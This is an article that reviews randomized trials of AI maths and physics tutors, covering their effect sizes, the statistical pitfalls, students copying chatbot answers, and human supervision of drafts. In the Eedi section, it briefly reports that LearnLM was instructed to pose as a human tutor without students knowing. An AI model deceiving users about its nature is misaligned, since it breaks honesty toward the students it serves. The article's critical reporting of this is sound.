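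The effect size in SD compares the loss with the spread of scores instead. Exam scores in the control group had an SD of 27.7 points, so the loss is 5.4/27.7 = 0.19 SD, enough to take an average student down to roughly the 42nd percentile. By Kraft's thresholds for education trials, an effect of this size is just short of large, and here it goes the wrong way. A four-problem exam is not very reliable, so a longer one might have shown a bigger loss in SD. (On the practice problems, the control group's average and SD happened to be almost equal, which is why 48 percent is also 0.48 SD.)

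The direction of the GPT Base result is more certain than its size. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.35 to −0.04 SD, from a serious loss to a trivial one. The comparison the researchers registered in advance, a simple difference between averages, gives a loss of 3.5 points, or 11 percent. The 17 percent figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the previous year's grades, the teacher, the grader and the session. Adjusting is sensible when classes differ. The loss is statistically significant in all the overall comparisons in the working paper, ranging from 3.5 to 6.9 points. Still, I would remember the result as "somewhat worse" rather than "17 percent worse".

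Missing chatbots and student absences seem not to have affected the results much. In five class sessions, students didn't get their assigned chatbot, for instance because the laptops arrived late. The researchers kept these students in their assigned groups, and excluding them leaves the results almost unchanged. About 12 percent of students missed a typical session, and the rate was similar in all three groups.

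The students took no pre-test, so the exam can't show how much anyone learned from a session. Students with GPT Base may well have known more after each session than before it, but they did worse on the exam than students who had spent the same period on the same problems with a textbook. That is still a bad result for a tutor, but "harm" here means that students learned less than they would have otherwise, not that they forgot mathematics they already knew.

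Both chatbots narrowed the differences between students' scores during practice, but the researchers found no significant narrowing on the exam in either group. Practice scores could therefore also mislead a school about whether AI helps weaker students catch up.

### What the students thought

After each exam, students answered a short questionnaire. The first question asked "How much do you think you learned from this whole class session?", with five options from "A great deal" to "Nothing at all". Another asked how well they had done on the exam, from "Excellent" to "Very Poorly". Students with GPT Base answered both questions much as the control group did, although they had done worse on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor did not report learning more than the control group. They rated their exam performance higher, although it was no better, and rated the practice session as more useful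 for the exam.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were too optimistic about the chatbots. The evidence for this is fairly good for GPT Tutor but weaker for GPT Base, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that there was none. The researchers used a model that treats the five options as ranges on a continuous scale with an SD of 1 among otherwise similar students. GPT Base students rated their exam performance 0.02 lower on that scale than the control group did, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.13, so they may have noticed some of the loss.

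The wording of the question is also a problem. Three of the five options were "Above Average", "Average" and "Below Average", so students probably compared themselves with the others in the room, who all had the same chatbot. If GPT Base lowered the whole class's scores, a typical student was still average and could accurately say so. Asking students how many of the four problems they had solved would have avoided this.

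Students with better grades the year before rated their exam performance higher, so students had some idea of how good they were at mathematics. They seem to have had much less idea of how the chatbot had affected them, which is hard to judge without knowing how they would have done on the exam without it.

Students also reported on the questionnaire how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the AI's help. GPT Base students offered 2.2 minutes more than the control group, and GPT Tutor students offered 3.7 minutes more. A company could correctly present this as evidence that students value its tutor, but the answers don't measure whether students had learned more. The question was about help *during* an exam, and the practice scores suggest that such help would have been worth the lost time.

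### Copying or wrong answers?

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It had the correct solutions, and it would not give them to students. We therefore can't tell from comparing the two groups whether GPT Base students did badly because the chatbot taught them wrong methods or because they copied its answers without learning any method.

To examine GPT-4's mistakes, the researchers gave GPT Base the students' most common request, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51 percent of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42 percent of replies, and in another 8 percent it used the right method but made arithmetic errors.

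These mistakes turned up in the students' practice work. The researchers estimate that GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points on problems that GPT-4 always got right, and would have lowered them by 9 points on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as reasoning errors, even though high school students should find arithmetic much easier to check. This suggests that many of them weren't checking. Copying could account for the entire gain in practice scores, since GPT Base students averaged about 42 points and a student who copied every answer would have got roughly half of them right.

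If the chatbot had taught students wrong methods, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 got wrong. The researchers found no significant sign of this for errors in reasoning. They estimate that GPT Base would have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points even if it had made no mistakes, so the mistakes would explain about 2 points of the drop.

That supports copying as the main cause, but not as strongly as the paper implies. The 3.5 points are not statistically significant on their own, and the data are also consistent with a moderate effect of wrong reasoning. The same regression also shows some links between GPT-4's error rates and the exam scores of students with *GPT Tutor*, which had the right solutions and rarely made these mistakes, so some of the estimates probably reflect chance or differences between the problems.

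The students' messages are more direct evidence. In the first session, 38 percent of opening messages to GPT Base just repeated the question, which the chatbot already had, 29 percent asked for the answer, and only 8 percent asked for help. In the fourth session, the shares were much the same, at 26, 36 and 9 percent respectively. Students using GPT Tutor changed their approach, and by the fourth session their most common opening message was an attempted answer (24 percent), followed by a request for help (22 percent). They also spent about two minutes (13 percent) longer with the chatbot per session.

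Many students asked for answers, handed in the chatbot's mistakes, and then did worse on similar problems on their own. Copying explains this pattern better than bad teaching does, but the students' messages don't prove that copying lowered anyone's exam score, because a student who asks for the answer may still study it carefully.

### Why didn't the hints help?

GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but it did not raise exam scores. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Tech & Learning that he had expected it to beat the control group. The confidence interval for GPT Tutor's effect runs from −0.11 to +0.08 SD, so the experiment was large enough to make even a gain of 0.10 SD, the median in Kraft's collection of education trials, look unlikely.

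Students may have done much better in practice with GPT Tutor, but no better on the exam minutes later, because the tutor made it easy to finish problems they couldn't solve on their own. Its replies indicated whether an answer was right, and its hints could include the next step. A student could guess, check, take a hint and guess again until the worksheet was correct. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the large number of attempted answers in the chats.

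Another possibility is that textbook practice is hard to improve on. The control students had just seen a teacher solve an example, then worked on very similar problems with only their notes. They got most of the problems wrong, but Soderstrom and Bjork found that people who make more errors in practice sometimes learn more.

The instructions clearly mattered, though. Both chatbots ran on the same model, but the exam scores of the students who used them differed by 0.18 SD. Contractor and Reyes list this figure alongside the results of five other experiments that steered learners to use the same AI tool in different ways. In an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Sungu described GPT Tutor as "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". A better tutor might have done more, but we can't tell from this experiment how much more.

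### Would it happen again?

GPT-4 is an old model, and later ones make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. On *YKS Uniform*, a set of 1,854 Turkish exam questions across the high school curriculum, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.7 percent correctly. The comparison with GPT-4's 51 percent is loose because the questions were different and covered many subjects.

A more accurate chatbot would not necessarily fix the problem. It should help if students did badly because the chatbot made mistakes, but if they did badly because they copied, it would give them more correct answers to copy. The researchers' estimates point to copying. Without mistakes, GPT Base would have raised practice scores by 36 points, as much as GPT Tutor did, and students would probably still have done a little worse on the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would then have even less reason to suspect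 a problem.

The school also matters. About three-quarters of its students had two parents with university degrees, and 62 percent had private tutors. Chatbots were still new in 2023, and students who have since learned to study with them might copy less or might have become better at copying. Practice also counted towards the grade, and students have less to gain from handing in copied answers where it doesn't.

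The exam was an easy test of transfer because its problems closely resembled the practice problems. This makes the GPT Base result more worrying, since students should have found it easiest to apply what they had learned to similar problems. The exam also did not test whether GPT Tutor's questions and hints helped students with less familiar problems, which might reward understanding more.

Students took each exam right after practising, and the researchers did not test them again weeks later. The GPT Base students might have caught up once they revised for their ordinary exams, or fallen further behind when later topics built on the ones they had missed. GPT Tutor also tried to get students to explain their work, which might have helped them only later. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reports a later mathematics experiment that included a delayed test.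 It found marginally significant gains when AI help was part of a program that made students master each exercise, and these gains were mostly on material the students had practised.

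## Harvard physics and GRE preparation: AI tutors compared with human teaching

The Turkish experiment compared a chatbot with a textbook, but two American trials compared AI tutors with human teaching, which is harder to beat. At Harvard, physics students did better on a short test after an AI lesson than after a class. In a trial of GRE preparation, students gained about as much from AI tutors as from expert human tutors, though the true difference could be larger than "about as much" suggests.

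### Two physics lessons, each taught two ways

Greg Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics at Harvard, ran the first trial with three colleagues in the autumn of 2023 and published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The 194 students were taking Kestin's introductory course for life science majors. The university's account, *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (Harvard Gazette, 2024), mentions no funder.

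One group of students learned about surface tension at home with an AI tutor while the others had the lesson in class. A week later, the groups swapped for a lesson on fluid flow. Because each student learns both ways in this crossover design, researchers can compare students with themselves, and it doesn't matter if one topic is harder. Suppose the AI tutor adds 1 point to a student's score and the fluid flow test is half a point harder. Students who used the AI for surface tension will score 1.5 points higher on their AI lesson than on their class lesson, while those who used it for fluid flow will score 0.5 points higher. The average of these differences is 1 point, which is the true effect.

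The tutor, PS2 Pal, ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models. According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin gave it the correct solutions and the feedback notes he planned to use in class, and students at home worked on the same activities as students in the classroom. Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning* reprints the tutor's instructions, which told it to keep replies to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem first. PS2 Pal could give the answer to a student who demanded it, but GPT Tutor in Turkey could not, so stricter rules about answers can't explain why the Harvard tutor did better against its comparison group than GPT Tutor did.

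The human teaching in this comparison was strong. Kestin uses active learning, in which students work on problems with their classmates, get feedback from him, and hear short explanations after they have struggled for a while. In Hake's survey of physics courses, classes of this general kind had about twice the normalized gain of traditional ones.

### Did the gain double?

Students took a short test, marked out of 6, before and after each lesson. The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, and rose to 4.5 after the AI lessons and 3.5 after the classes. Kestin and colleagues reported that the AI had more than doubled the gain, since (4.5 − 2.75)/(3.5 − 2.75) = 1.75/0.75 ≈ 2.3.

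This calculation subtracts the same 2.75 from everyone's score. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026), a blog post that reworks the trial's public data, instead subtracts each student's own pre-test score. The median gain is then 1.58 points with the AI and 1.21 in class, so the AI gain is 31 percent larger rather than 130 percent. After adjustment for pre-test scores, students scored 0.69 points out of 6 higher with the AI lesson than in class, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.93. The AI lesson clearly produced better scores, but the apparent doubling of the gain comes from subtracting the same number from every score.

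The economics blog post *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025) quotes an effect of 0.63 standard deviations (SD) from the preprint. This agrees with the re-analysis, whose standard error implies that scores had an SD of about 1.1 points. Shimabukuro (2025), in a summary written with AI assistance, gives a range of 0.73 to 1.3 SD for the published article. An effect of 1.3 SD would be about 1.4 points, twice the adjusted difference, so the preprint's figure is safer. It is still three times Kraft's threshold for a large effect.

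Only 122 of the students (63 percent) have results for both lessons. The data contain 174 results from classes and 142 from AI lessons, so 52 students have only a class result and 20 have only an AI result. The missing results may make the AI look better than it is, but probably not by much, since the difference between the two lessons is 0.61 points among the 122 students with both results.

The claim that students learned more "in less time" is less well supported. The median student spent 49 minutes with the AI, compared with 60 minutes for the class. Liang, who works on a commercial AI tutor, points out that the researchers assumed the 60 minutes, and that recorded times on the AI platform ranged from 32 seconds to 211 minutes. Some students may have left the page open without studying, and others may have studied for much longer than a class lasts.

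### What an hour at Harvard can show

The AI lesson differed from the class in several ways, since students worked alone, at home and at their own pace, with a tutor that had the solutions. A third group, working through the same problems at home with printed hints and solutions, would have shown how much the conversation with the AI added. Without such a group, the trial is evidence that the AI lesson as a whole worked better than the class, but a school can't tell from it which parts are worth buying.

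Students also took the post-test where they had studied, so those in the AI lesson took it at home. Liang asks whether they might have used AI on it. The Hechinger Report says the home sessions were supervised over Zoom, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The bigger limitation is the test, which had six points and which students took immediately after the lesson it covered. Kestin was still studying retention two years later, according to Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025). Both topics concerned the behaviour of fluids, and the students were at Harvard, so they probably had little trouble studying alone for an hour under supervision. Kestin recommends using the tutor to introduce new material before class, not to replace the class.

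Effects over a whole course seem to be smaller. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, which were randomly assigned to introduce them immediately or after a term. The tools raised scores on exams without AI by 0.26 to 0.32 SD, about half the Harvard effect. A term's exam covers much more than one lesson, and students had time to forget, so this is roughly what one would expect if the Harvard result were real but inflated by its test. Li and colleagues also found no detectable change in engagement, whereas the Harvard students reported being more engaged with the AI, probably because a new tool is more exciting for two lessons than for a whole term.

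### An hour of GRE tutoring

The GRE trial had far more participants, 2,383 in all. Northcutt and colleagues work at Handshake AI, part of the student jobs platform Handshake. The company funded the study, and they recruited students through its platform in the summer of 2026, paying each $50 regardless of score. Some participants did both the mathematics and verbal sections, so there were 2,469 sessions. Each session included an hour with an AI tutor (2,139 sessions), a human tutor (140) or unrelated videos (190), assigned at random.

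Each section had 13 AI tutors. Unlike PS2 Pal, they were general-purpose models with fairly brief instructions, planned their own lessons and wrote their own practice problems. The human tutors had written GRE questions professionally or had taught GRE students for at least five years. They taught by video call without AI, whereas in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), human tutors checked every message that an AI drafted.

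Former GRE question writers wrote new questions for both versions of each test, to avoid any that the models might have seen in training. Students took one version as the pre-test and the other as the post-test, with either version first. Each question on one version matched a question on the other in format, subtopic and difficulty label. Human and AI tutors both received the student's pre-test mistakes, so a tutor who worked through them was preparing the student for very similar questions. That is a reasonable way to prepare for the GRE, whose questions are quite predictable, but it makes the post-test an easy test of transfer.

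After adjustment for pre-test scores, students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group (95 percent interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. Students with human tutors gained 7.04 points more than the control group. In the direct comparison, which also adjusts for the version of the test, students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than those with human tutors.

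### How to show that two tutors are equally good

A difference of 0.58 points is too small to be statistically significant, but that alone would not show that AI tutors are as good as human ones, because a small trial can miss a real difference. Gains in this trial had an SD of about 16.4 points. In a trial with only 20 students per group, the standard error of the difference would be 16.4 × √(2/20) = 5.2 points, so only a difference of more than 10 points would be significant. If an AI tutor were 7 points worse than a human one, enough to wipe out the whole benefit of human tutoring, about three in four such trials would still find no significant difference.

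In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. Then, instead of assuming no difference as in a standard significance test, they assume that the true difference is at least as large as the margin until the data show otherwise. They usually run two one-sided tests, one for whether the AI could be worse than the human tutors by the margin or more, and one for whether it could be better by that much. If researchers can reject both possibilities at the 5 percent level, they conclude that the AI and human tutors are equivalent.

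Northcutt and colleagues set the margin at 0.25 SD of the gains, or 4.09 points. Their confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.46 points, so the distances from the observed difference to the two ends of the margin are

(−0.58 + 4.09)/0.46 = 7.6 standard errors

(4.09 + 0.58)/0.46 = 10.2 standard errors

In a large sample, 1.64 standard errors would be enough. Here the threshold is about 3.5, for a reason explained below, and both distances exceed it. A quicker way to reach the same answer is to check whether the 90 percent confidence interval, from −2.18 to 1.03 points, lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent error at one end.)

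| GRE section | AI minus human, in points | 90% interval | Margin | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |
| Mathematics | +0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | No |

The combined result averages a small AI lead in mathematics with a larger human lead in the verbal section. The verbal interval extends past the margin and lies entirely below zero, which is some evidence that human tutors are better at teaching verbal reasoning. The difference between the two sections could be due to chance. Even so, the combined result gives little reassurance about using an AI tutor to prepare for the verbal section.

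### What the margin lets through

The margin of 0.25 SD is large relative to the benefit of human tutoring, which beat unrelated videos by only 7.04 points. An AI tutor that was 4 points worse than human tutoring would lose more than half of that benefit and still fall inside the margin. Measured against the spread of test scores, which is about 20 points, the margin is 0.2 SD, and Kraft would classify any effect above that as large. Among the control students in Contractor and Reyes, a college grade average one SD higher was associated with a test score only 0.22 SD higher. Northcutt and colleagues point to similar margins in earlier analyses of reading comprehension and psychotherapy, but those analyses offer little guidance on how large a loss in GRE preparation is acceptable.

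The data are better than the margin requires, though. At the lower end of the combined interval, the AI tutors would be 2.18 points worse than the human tutors, a loss of just under a third of the human tutors' benefit. If the interval is right, it is fairer to say that the AI tutors probably lose no more than a third of that benefit than to call the two equivalent.

The 140 human sessions share a few tutors, and students who took both sections link some of those tutors together. The sessions therefore form only seven separate clusters, one of which contains 102 sessions. This leaves the analysis with 1.59 degrees of freedom, which means the standard error rests on roughly one or two independent pieces of information. The threshold is therefore 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.64.

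The standard error also looks suspiciously small. The reported interval implies 0.46 points, but treating every session as unrelated would give about 1.4, and sharing tutors normally increases uncertainty. With so little independent information, the estimated standard error can easily be too low, and the high threshold compensates for this. As a rough check, a standard error of 1.4 and the ordinary threshold would give an interval from about −2.9 to 1.8 points, which is wider but still inside the margin.

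The researchers' own checks gave mixed results. Leaving out the 86 students who took both sections raises the degrees of freedom to 7.44 and gives an interval of −1.62 to 1.52. A simpler analysis, which grouped sessions by tutor and compared raw gains, did not establish equivalence in either section. But raw gains favor the human tutors, because their students started with lower scores. On balance, the AI tutors probably came close to the human tutors in mathematics. A study would need many more human tutors, rather than more AI sessions, to settle the question.

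Claims about individual AI tutors are weaker still. Northcutt and colleagues compared each of 12 AI tutors with the human tutors, and six passed the equivalence test. One was Gemma 4 31B, a small open model that cost about 7 cents per session, compared with a market rate of $75 for a human tutor. Its p-value was 0.044, below the 0.05 threshold for passing. The researchers did not correct for running 12 tests. If every AI tutor were worse than the human tutors by exactly the equivalence margin, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent. The standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.004. Gemma's is well above that, so although it may be excellent value, this result doesn't establish that it teaches as well as a person.

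### Grading the tutor instead of the student

Trials like these take months and cost a lot, and companies release newer models before the results appear. Many researchers therefore grade what the tutor writes instead of what students learn. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models were well behind human teachers on MathTutorBench, a 2025 benchmark of mathematics tutoring by Macina and colleagues. The GRE trial seems to conflict with this finding, possibly because it used newer models and because a tutor can explain things less well than a human teacher and still get students through an hour of useful practice.

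Such grades also depend on the marker. Lee and colleagues had five small open models tutor another language model, which played students with algebra misconceptions. After five turns, the simulated student attempted a new problem, and the researchers marked the same 2,250 dialogues in three ways. A program that looked for the exact answer passed 42.1 percent. One that extracted any number and allowed for small differences passed 45.8 percent. A language model that also gave credit for sound reasoning passed 81.3 percent.

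Formatting can't explain most of the gap, because the more forgiving number check barely raised the score. Many simulated students must have written something that sounded like understanding without giving the right number. Four language models gave similar marks and mostly agreed with human markers, so the lenient score is consistent, but that doesn't make it a measure of learning. The model playing the student could probably do the algebra from the start. Also, a student who can explain common denominators but can't add two fractions will still fail the exam.

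Another experiment in the same work casts doubt on ranking tutors this way. When Lee and colleagues told the tutors which misconception the student had, the success rate was almost the same as when they deliberately named the wrong one. They conclude that the tutors were not reliably using the diagnosis. The simulated students may also have recovered almost regardless of what the tutors told them, in which case the score can't distinguish good tutoring from bad.

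The GRE trial allows a more direct check because it has both ratings and learning gains for the same AI tutors. In a second study, 51 expert human tutors compared pairs of AI-written lesson plans without knowing which models had written them, and tended to prefer those by Anthropic's Opus models. Students of Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, had the largest average gain of the 12 AI tutors (16.0 points), but students of the newer Opus 5 had the third smallest (12.6).

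Northcutt and colleagues also searched the transcripts for six signs of good teaching, such as asking students to explain their reasoning or inviting them to try a problem early on. The 12 AI tutors' ranking on these signs had almost no correlation (−0.01) with their ranking by student gains. The human tutors scored lower on the six signs than every AI tutor, but their students gained more than the students of nine of the 12 AI tutors. The human tutors scored low partly because the researchers applied the same rules to typed chats and spoken lessons. Only 10 percent of the human tutors' transcripts met the rule for an early invitation to try a problem, perhaps because people spend the first few turns of a video call exchanging greetings.

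The trial gives no evidence that such ratings predict gains, but it could hardly have detected a link. The 12 average gains have an SD of 1.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 1.2. If the AI tutors hardly differ in how much their students learn, no rating can predict which is best. A proper test would need tutors that differ more, including some bad ones, or far more students per tutor.

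Students' activity during the session was more informative. In mathematics, getting ten more practice problems right on the first attempt was associated with a gain 5.6 points higher, even among students with the same AI tutor and pre-test score. This may be because practice helps, or because quick learners get more problems right. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that fast replies also help, since students sent more messages to tutors that answered quickly, and students who sent more messages got more practice problems right. But average gains were not higher with the AI tutors that replied faster.

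Expert ratings can still reveal mistakes. Fewer students disputed the marked answers from the AI tutors whose practice problems experts preferred. Students disputed about 11 percent of the mathematics problems they answered with GPT-5.4 mini, so it is worth checking its answer key before giving it to a class.

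## UK classrooms: diagnostic questions as a running check on learning

Formative assessment means checking what students understand during a course and using the results to change the teaching. The results of a final exam come too late for this. Paul Black and Dylan Wiliam made the idea popular with *Assessment and Classroom Learning* (1998), a long review of classroom research. Their definition, which Corwin Connect quotes, covers everything teachers or students do that yields information "to be used as feedback to modify the teaching and learning activities". A quiz is therefore formative only if teachers or students act on the results, as when half a class gets a fractions question wrong and the teacher goes over it the next morning instead of only recording the marks.

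Black and Wiliam put the effects of formative assessment at 0.4 to 0.7 SD, according to Great Schools Partnership's *Inside Black Box MM Summary* (2017), which would be very large by Kraft's thresholds. Randy Bennett, a testing researcher, objected in 2011 that the studies behind this range were too different from one another to support any general figure. In the same year, Neal Kingston and Brooke Nash reviewed more than 300 studies of formative assessment in schools and found only 13 that reported enough to calculate an effect. The average effect was 0.20 SD, half the low end of Black and Wiliam's range.

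Eedi, a British company, runs a mathematics platform built on diagnostic questions, whose wrong options each match a known misconception. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Craig Barton, who built the platform, describes two trials of it without an AI tutor. The first followed 3,448 pupils in 20 schools for two years from Year 7 (ages 11 to 12). It found no clear effect after six months, an effect of 0.17 SD after a year and about 0.3 SD after two. The second found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Barton attributes the difference to teachers using the results in the first trial, for instance by starting a lesson with the homework question most pupils had got wrong, whereas only a third of teachers in the second used Eedi in the classroom. This is what we would expect from Black and Wiliam's definition, but it is not strong evidence because he compared the trials after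 seeing their results.

An AI tutor can use a student's wrong answer to decide what to say next, and a researcher can use the same answers to judge the tutor without writing a separate test. These uses conflict because a tutor should help the student as soon as they make a mistake, but the researcher wants to know what the student can do without help.

### A chat after every mistake

Google and Eedi tried to do both in the trial they report in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools that already used Eedi for an hour a week.

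Students worked through short units, each on one topic. If they got the first question right, they moved on to the next unit. If they got it wrong, they received help and tried the same question again. After a second mistake, they had two attempts at a new question on the same topic. The units came in sequences of five, and each built on the one before.

The platform randomly assigned 91 students to static hints, short messages that Eedi had written in advance for each wrong option. The other 74 got a chat with a tutor. At the start of each chat, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor would write the messages or supervise LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, with instructions to ask guiding questions and not give the answer. The tutor approved,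 edited or replaced every draft before the student saw it. Seventeen tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs, often on the same day.

Randomizing each chat separately lets a small trial get more information from each student. The main analysis has 504 human sessions and 467 LearnLM sessions, about 13 per student, so most students probably had several of each and can be compared with themselves, as in the Harvard crossover. Students also couldn't see which kind of session they were in, so they had no reason to try harder in one kind.

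This design can only detect immediate effects. If a LearnLM session teaches a student to check their reasoning, they will take that habit into their next session with a human tutor, and the benefit will be counted for both kinds of session. The tutors may also have made the two kinds of session more alike, since several said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM's drafts.

The comparison with hints is less reliable because students could cancel a chat before the first message arrived, and they then got a hint. The researchers counted these cases as hints, although the platform had assigned the students to tutoring. Cancelling can't favour LearnLM over the human tutors, because students didn't know which they would get. But students who cancel may be less patient or more confident than others, which could affect the comparison with hints.

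### Three measures of success

The table gives the success rates after adjustment for students' earlier performance.

| Outcome after a mistake | Static hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised | LearnLM minus human, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on retrying the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | +1.8 (−1.7 to 5.4) |
| Right on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.4 (−2.5 to 3.3) |
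| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | +5.5 (−1.4 to 12.4) |

Success on the retry is the weakest evidence of learning, because the student has just spent several minutes discussing the same question and may only remember where the discussion ended. Over 90 percent of chats led the student to the right answer, but this is closer to what Soderstrom and Bjork call performance than to learning.

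The researchers call the second outcome "misconception resolution", which overstates what it measures, because a student who learned nothing could pass by guessing. On the retry they can rule out the option they chose first, so they have a 2/3 chance of failing. They then have a 3/4 chance of failing the new question and a 2/3 chance of failing its retry. The chance of failing all three attempts is 2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3, so two in three such students would "resolve" their misconception by luck. With so many passes, it is also hard to show that one kind of tutor is better than the other.

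The first question of the next unit is the most useful check, because students answer it before receiving any help with it. Students tutored by LearnLM got it right 5.5 percentage points more often than students tutored by humans. Their success rate was close to the 69.0 percent achieved by students who had needed no help in the previous unit.

The researchers used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior, a starting assumption about how large the effect might be. Their prior was weak, so the result depended almost entirely on the data. They found a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM sessions led to better transfer than human ones, but this is weaker evidence than it may sound. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, which puts the difference 1.6 standard errors from zero, and it would not be significant in a conventional test. Suppose someone had been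 95 percent sure beforehand that the true difference was less than 6 points in either direction. After seeing these data, they should put the probability that LearnLM was better at about 84 percent and expect a lead of about 2 points.

The analysis also excludes students who did not start the next unit on the same day. Students started it that day after 75 percent of the human sessions and 70 percent of the LearnLM sessions. The gap could be chance, but LearnLM sessions may have taken longer. When tutors later acted out both kinds, with colleagues playing the students, supervised LearnLM sessions lasted 5.1 minutes on average and human ones 3.9. If slower students ran out of lesson time more often after LearnLM sessions, the students who remained would make LearnLM look better.

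LearnLM's lead over static hints is firmer, at 10.1 points with an interval of 4.6 to 15.4. That interval is somewhat too narrow, because it is about as wide as it would be if every answer came from a different student, and at most 165 students gave the 2,385 answers that followed a hint. The lead would probably still be clear of zero if the calculation allowed for this. But it was measured with one multiple-choice question, minutes after the chat, on a topic that builds on the last one. The researchers describe the lead as a sign of durable learning, but showing that would require a test weeks later.

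### The teacher behind the AI tutor

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors sent 74.4 percent of them unchanged, or 76.4 percent counting drafts where they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and no harmful content. One draft contained a word in Chinese, and others misstated the question or the student's answer.

The review found five errors in the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, a rate of 0.5 percent. It did not cover the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, so it would have missed any mistake that a tutor supervising several chats at once let through. The rate of 0.1 percent across all 3,617 drafts is therefore a minimum.

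Tutors edited LearnLM's messages most often because of pacing (44 percent of edits), not factual mistakes. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer. One tutor imagined the student replying, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 34 percent of edits made a message clearer or fitted it better to the problem, and 20 percent changed its tone.

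Teachers approved 76 percent of LearnLM's drafts, and a session contained about eight drafts. If each draft had the same independent chance of approval, only about 12 percent of sessions (0.764⁸) would have had no change larger than a deleted emoji. The true share is higher if, as seems probable, edits clustered in difficult chats, but many students must still have had a conversation that a teacher had changed. Each change also affected what the student wrote next, and therefore what LearnLM drafted next.

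The trial therefore compares a teacher who receives AI drafts with the same teacher working without them, and can't show how LearnLM would do alone. Without the edits for pacing, more students might have become frustrated and left. LearnLM also had instructions to pose as a human tutor. Students had agreed to a trial in which tutors might use AI, but they didn't know when this was happening, and some might have put in less effort if they had known their tutor was an AI.

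Another trial tested AI help for tutors more directly. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describe Tutor CoPilot, which offers a human tutor three suggested replies to choose from, edit or replace. In a trial with 1,000 elementary school students in the spring of 2024, students whose tutors had the software were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was up to 9 points among students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the software were also 10 points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking. Similarly, Bibi Groot, who co-led the Eedi trial, suspects that LearnLM made students do more of the reasoning, while the human tutors in that trial fixed misconceptions as fast as they could.

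Human supervision also limits how much money AI can save. In the acted sessions, LearnLM's help let a tutor handle about 41 sessions an hour instead of 35, which lowered the cost of each from roughly £1.00 to £0.86. Barton says Eedi wants to move to a system where the AI runs on its own and calls in a human only when a chat goes wrong. That would save much more but remove the checks that every student in the trial had.

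A newer British study found that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026). Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one AI tool struggled to give students good feedback and that the government plans to provide AI tutors to disadvantaged students.

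### Does the tutor need to know the mistake?

Eedi's approach assumes that a tutor can help more if the misconception behind a wrong answer is known. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that tested part of this assumption. The experiment taught 400 American adults to turn descriptions of fences into equations, and no human checked the AI's messages. In one problem, 500 feet of fencing has to enclose a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate, which gives 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, apparently thinking that the gate replaced a whole side.

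After each of three practice problems, a quarter of participants saw only the correct equation. Another quarter also saw a prewritten general explanation of it. Another group got that explanation and, if they had made a mistake, two or three sentences from an AI about their particular error. The last group discussed their mistakes with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies.

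Adding an explanation of the particular error to the general explanation made no detectable difference to scores on the final test. Explanations also didn't clearly help more than the correct equation. But on the three test questions that resembled the practice problems, participants who talked to the tutor scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than those who read explanations. They did no better on the other two questions, one of which combined several skills while the other involved a type of fence they hadn't practised.

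Diagnosis may still be useful. With about 100 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the two kinds of explanation only if it was about 0.4 SD or larger, so it could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit of 0.2 SD. The personalized explanation was also added to the general one, so it may have told people what they could already work out.

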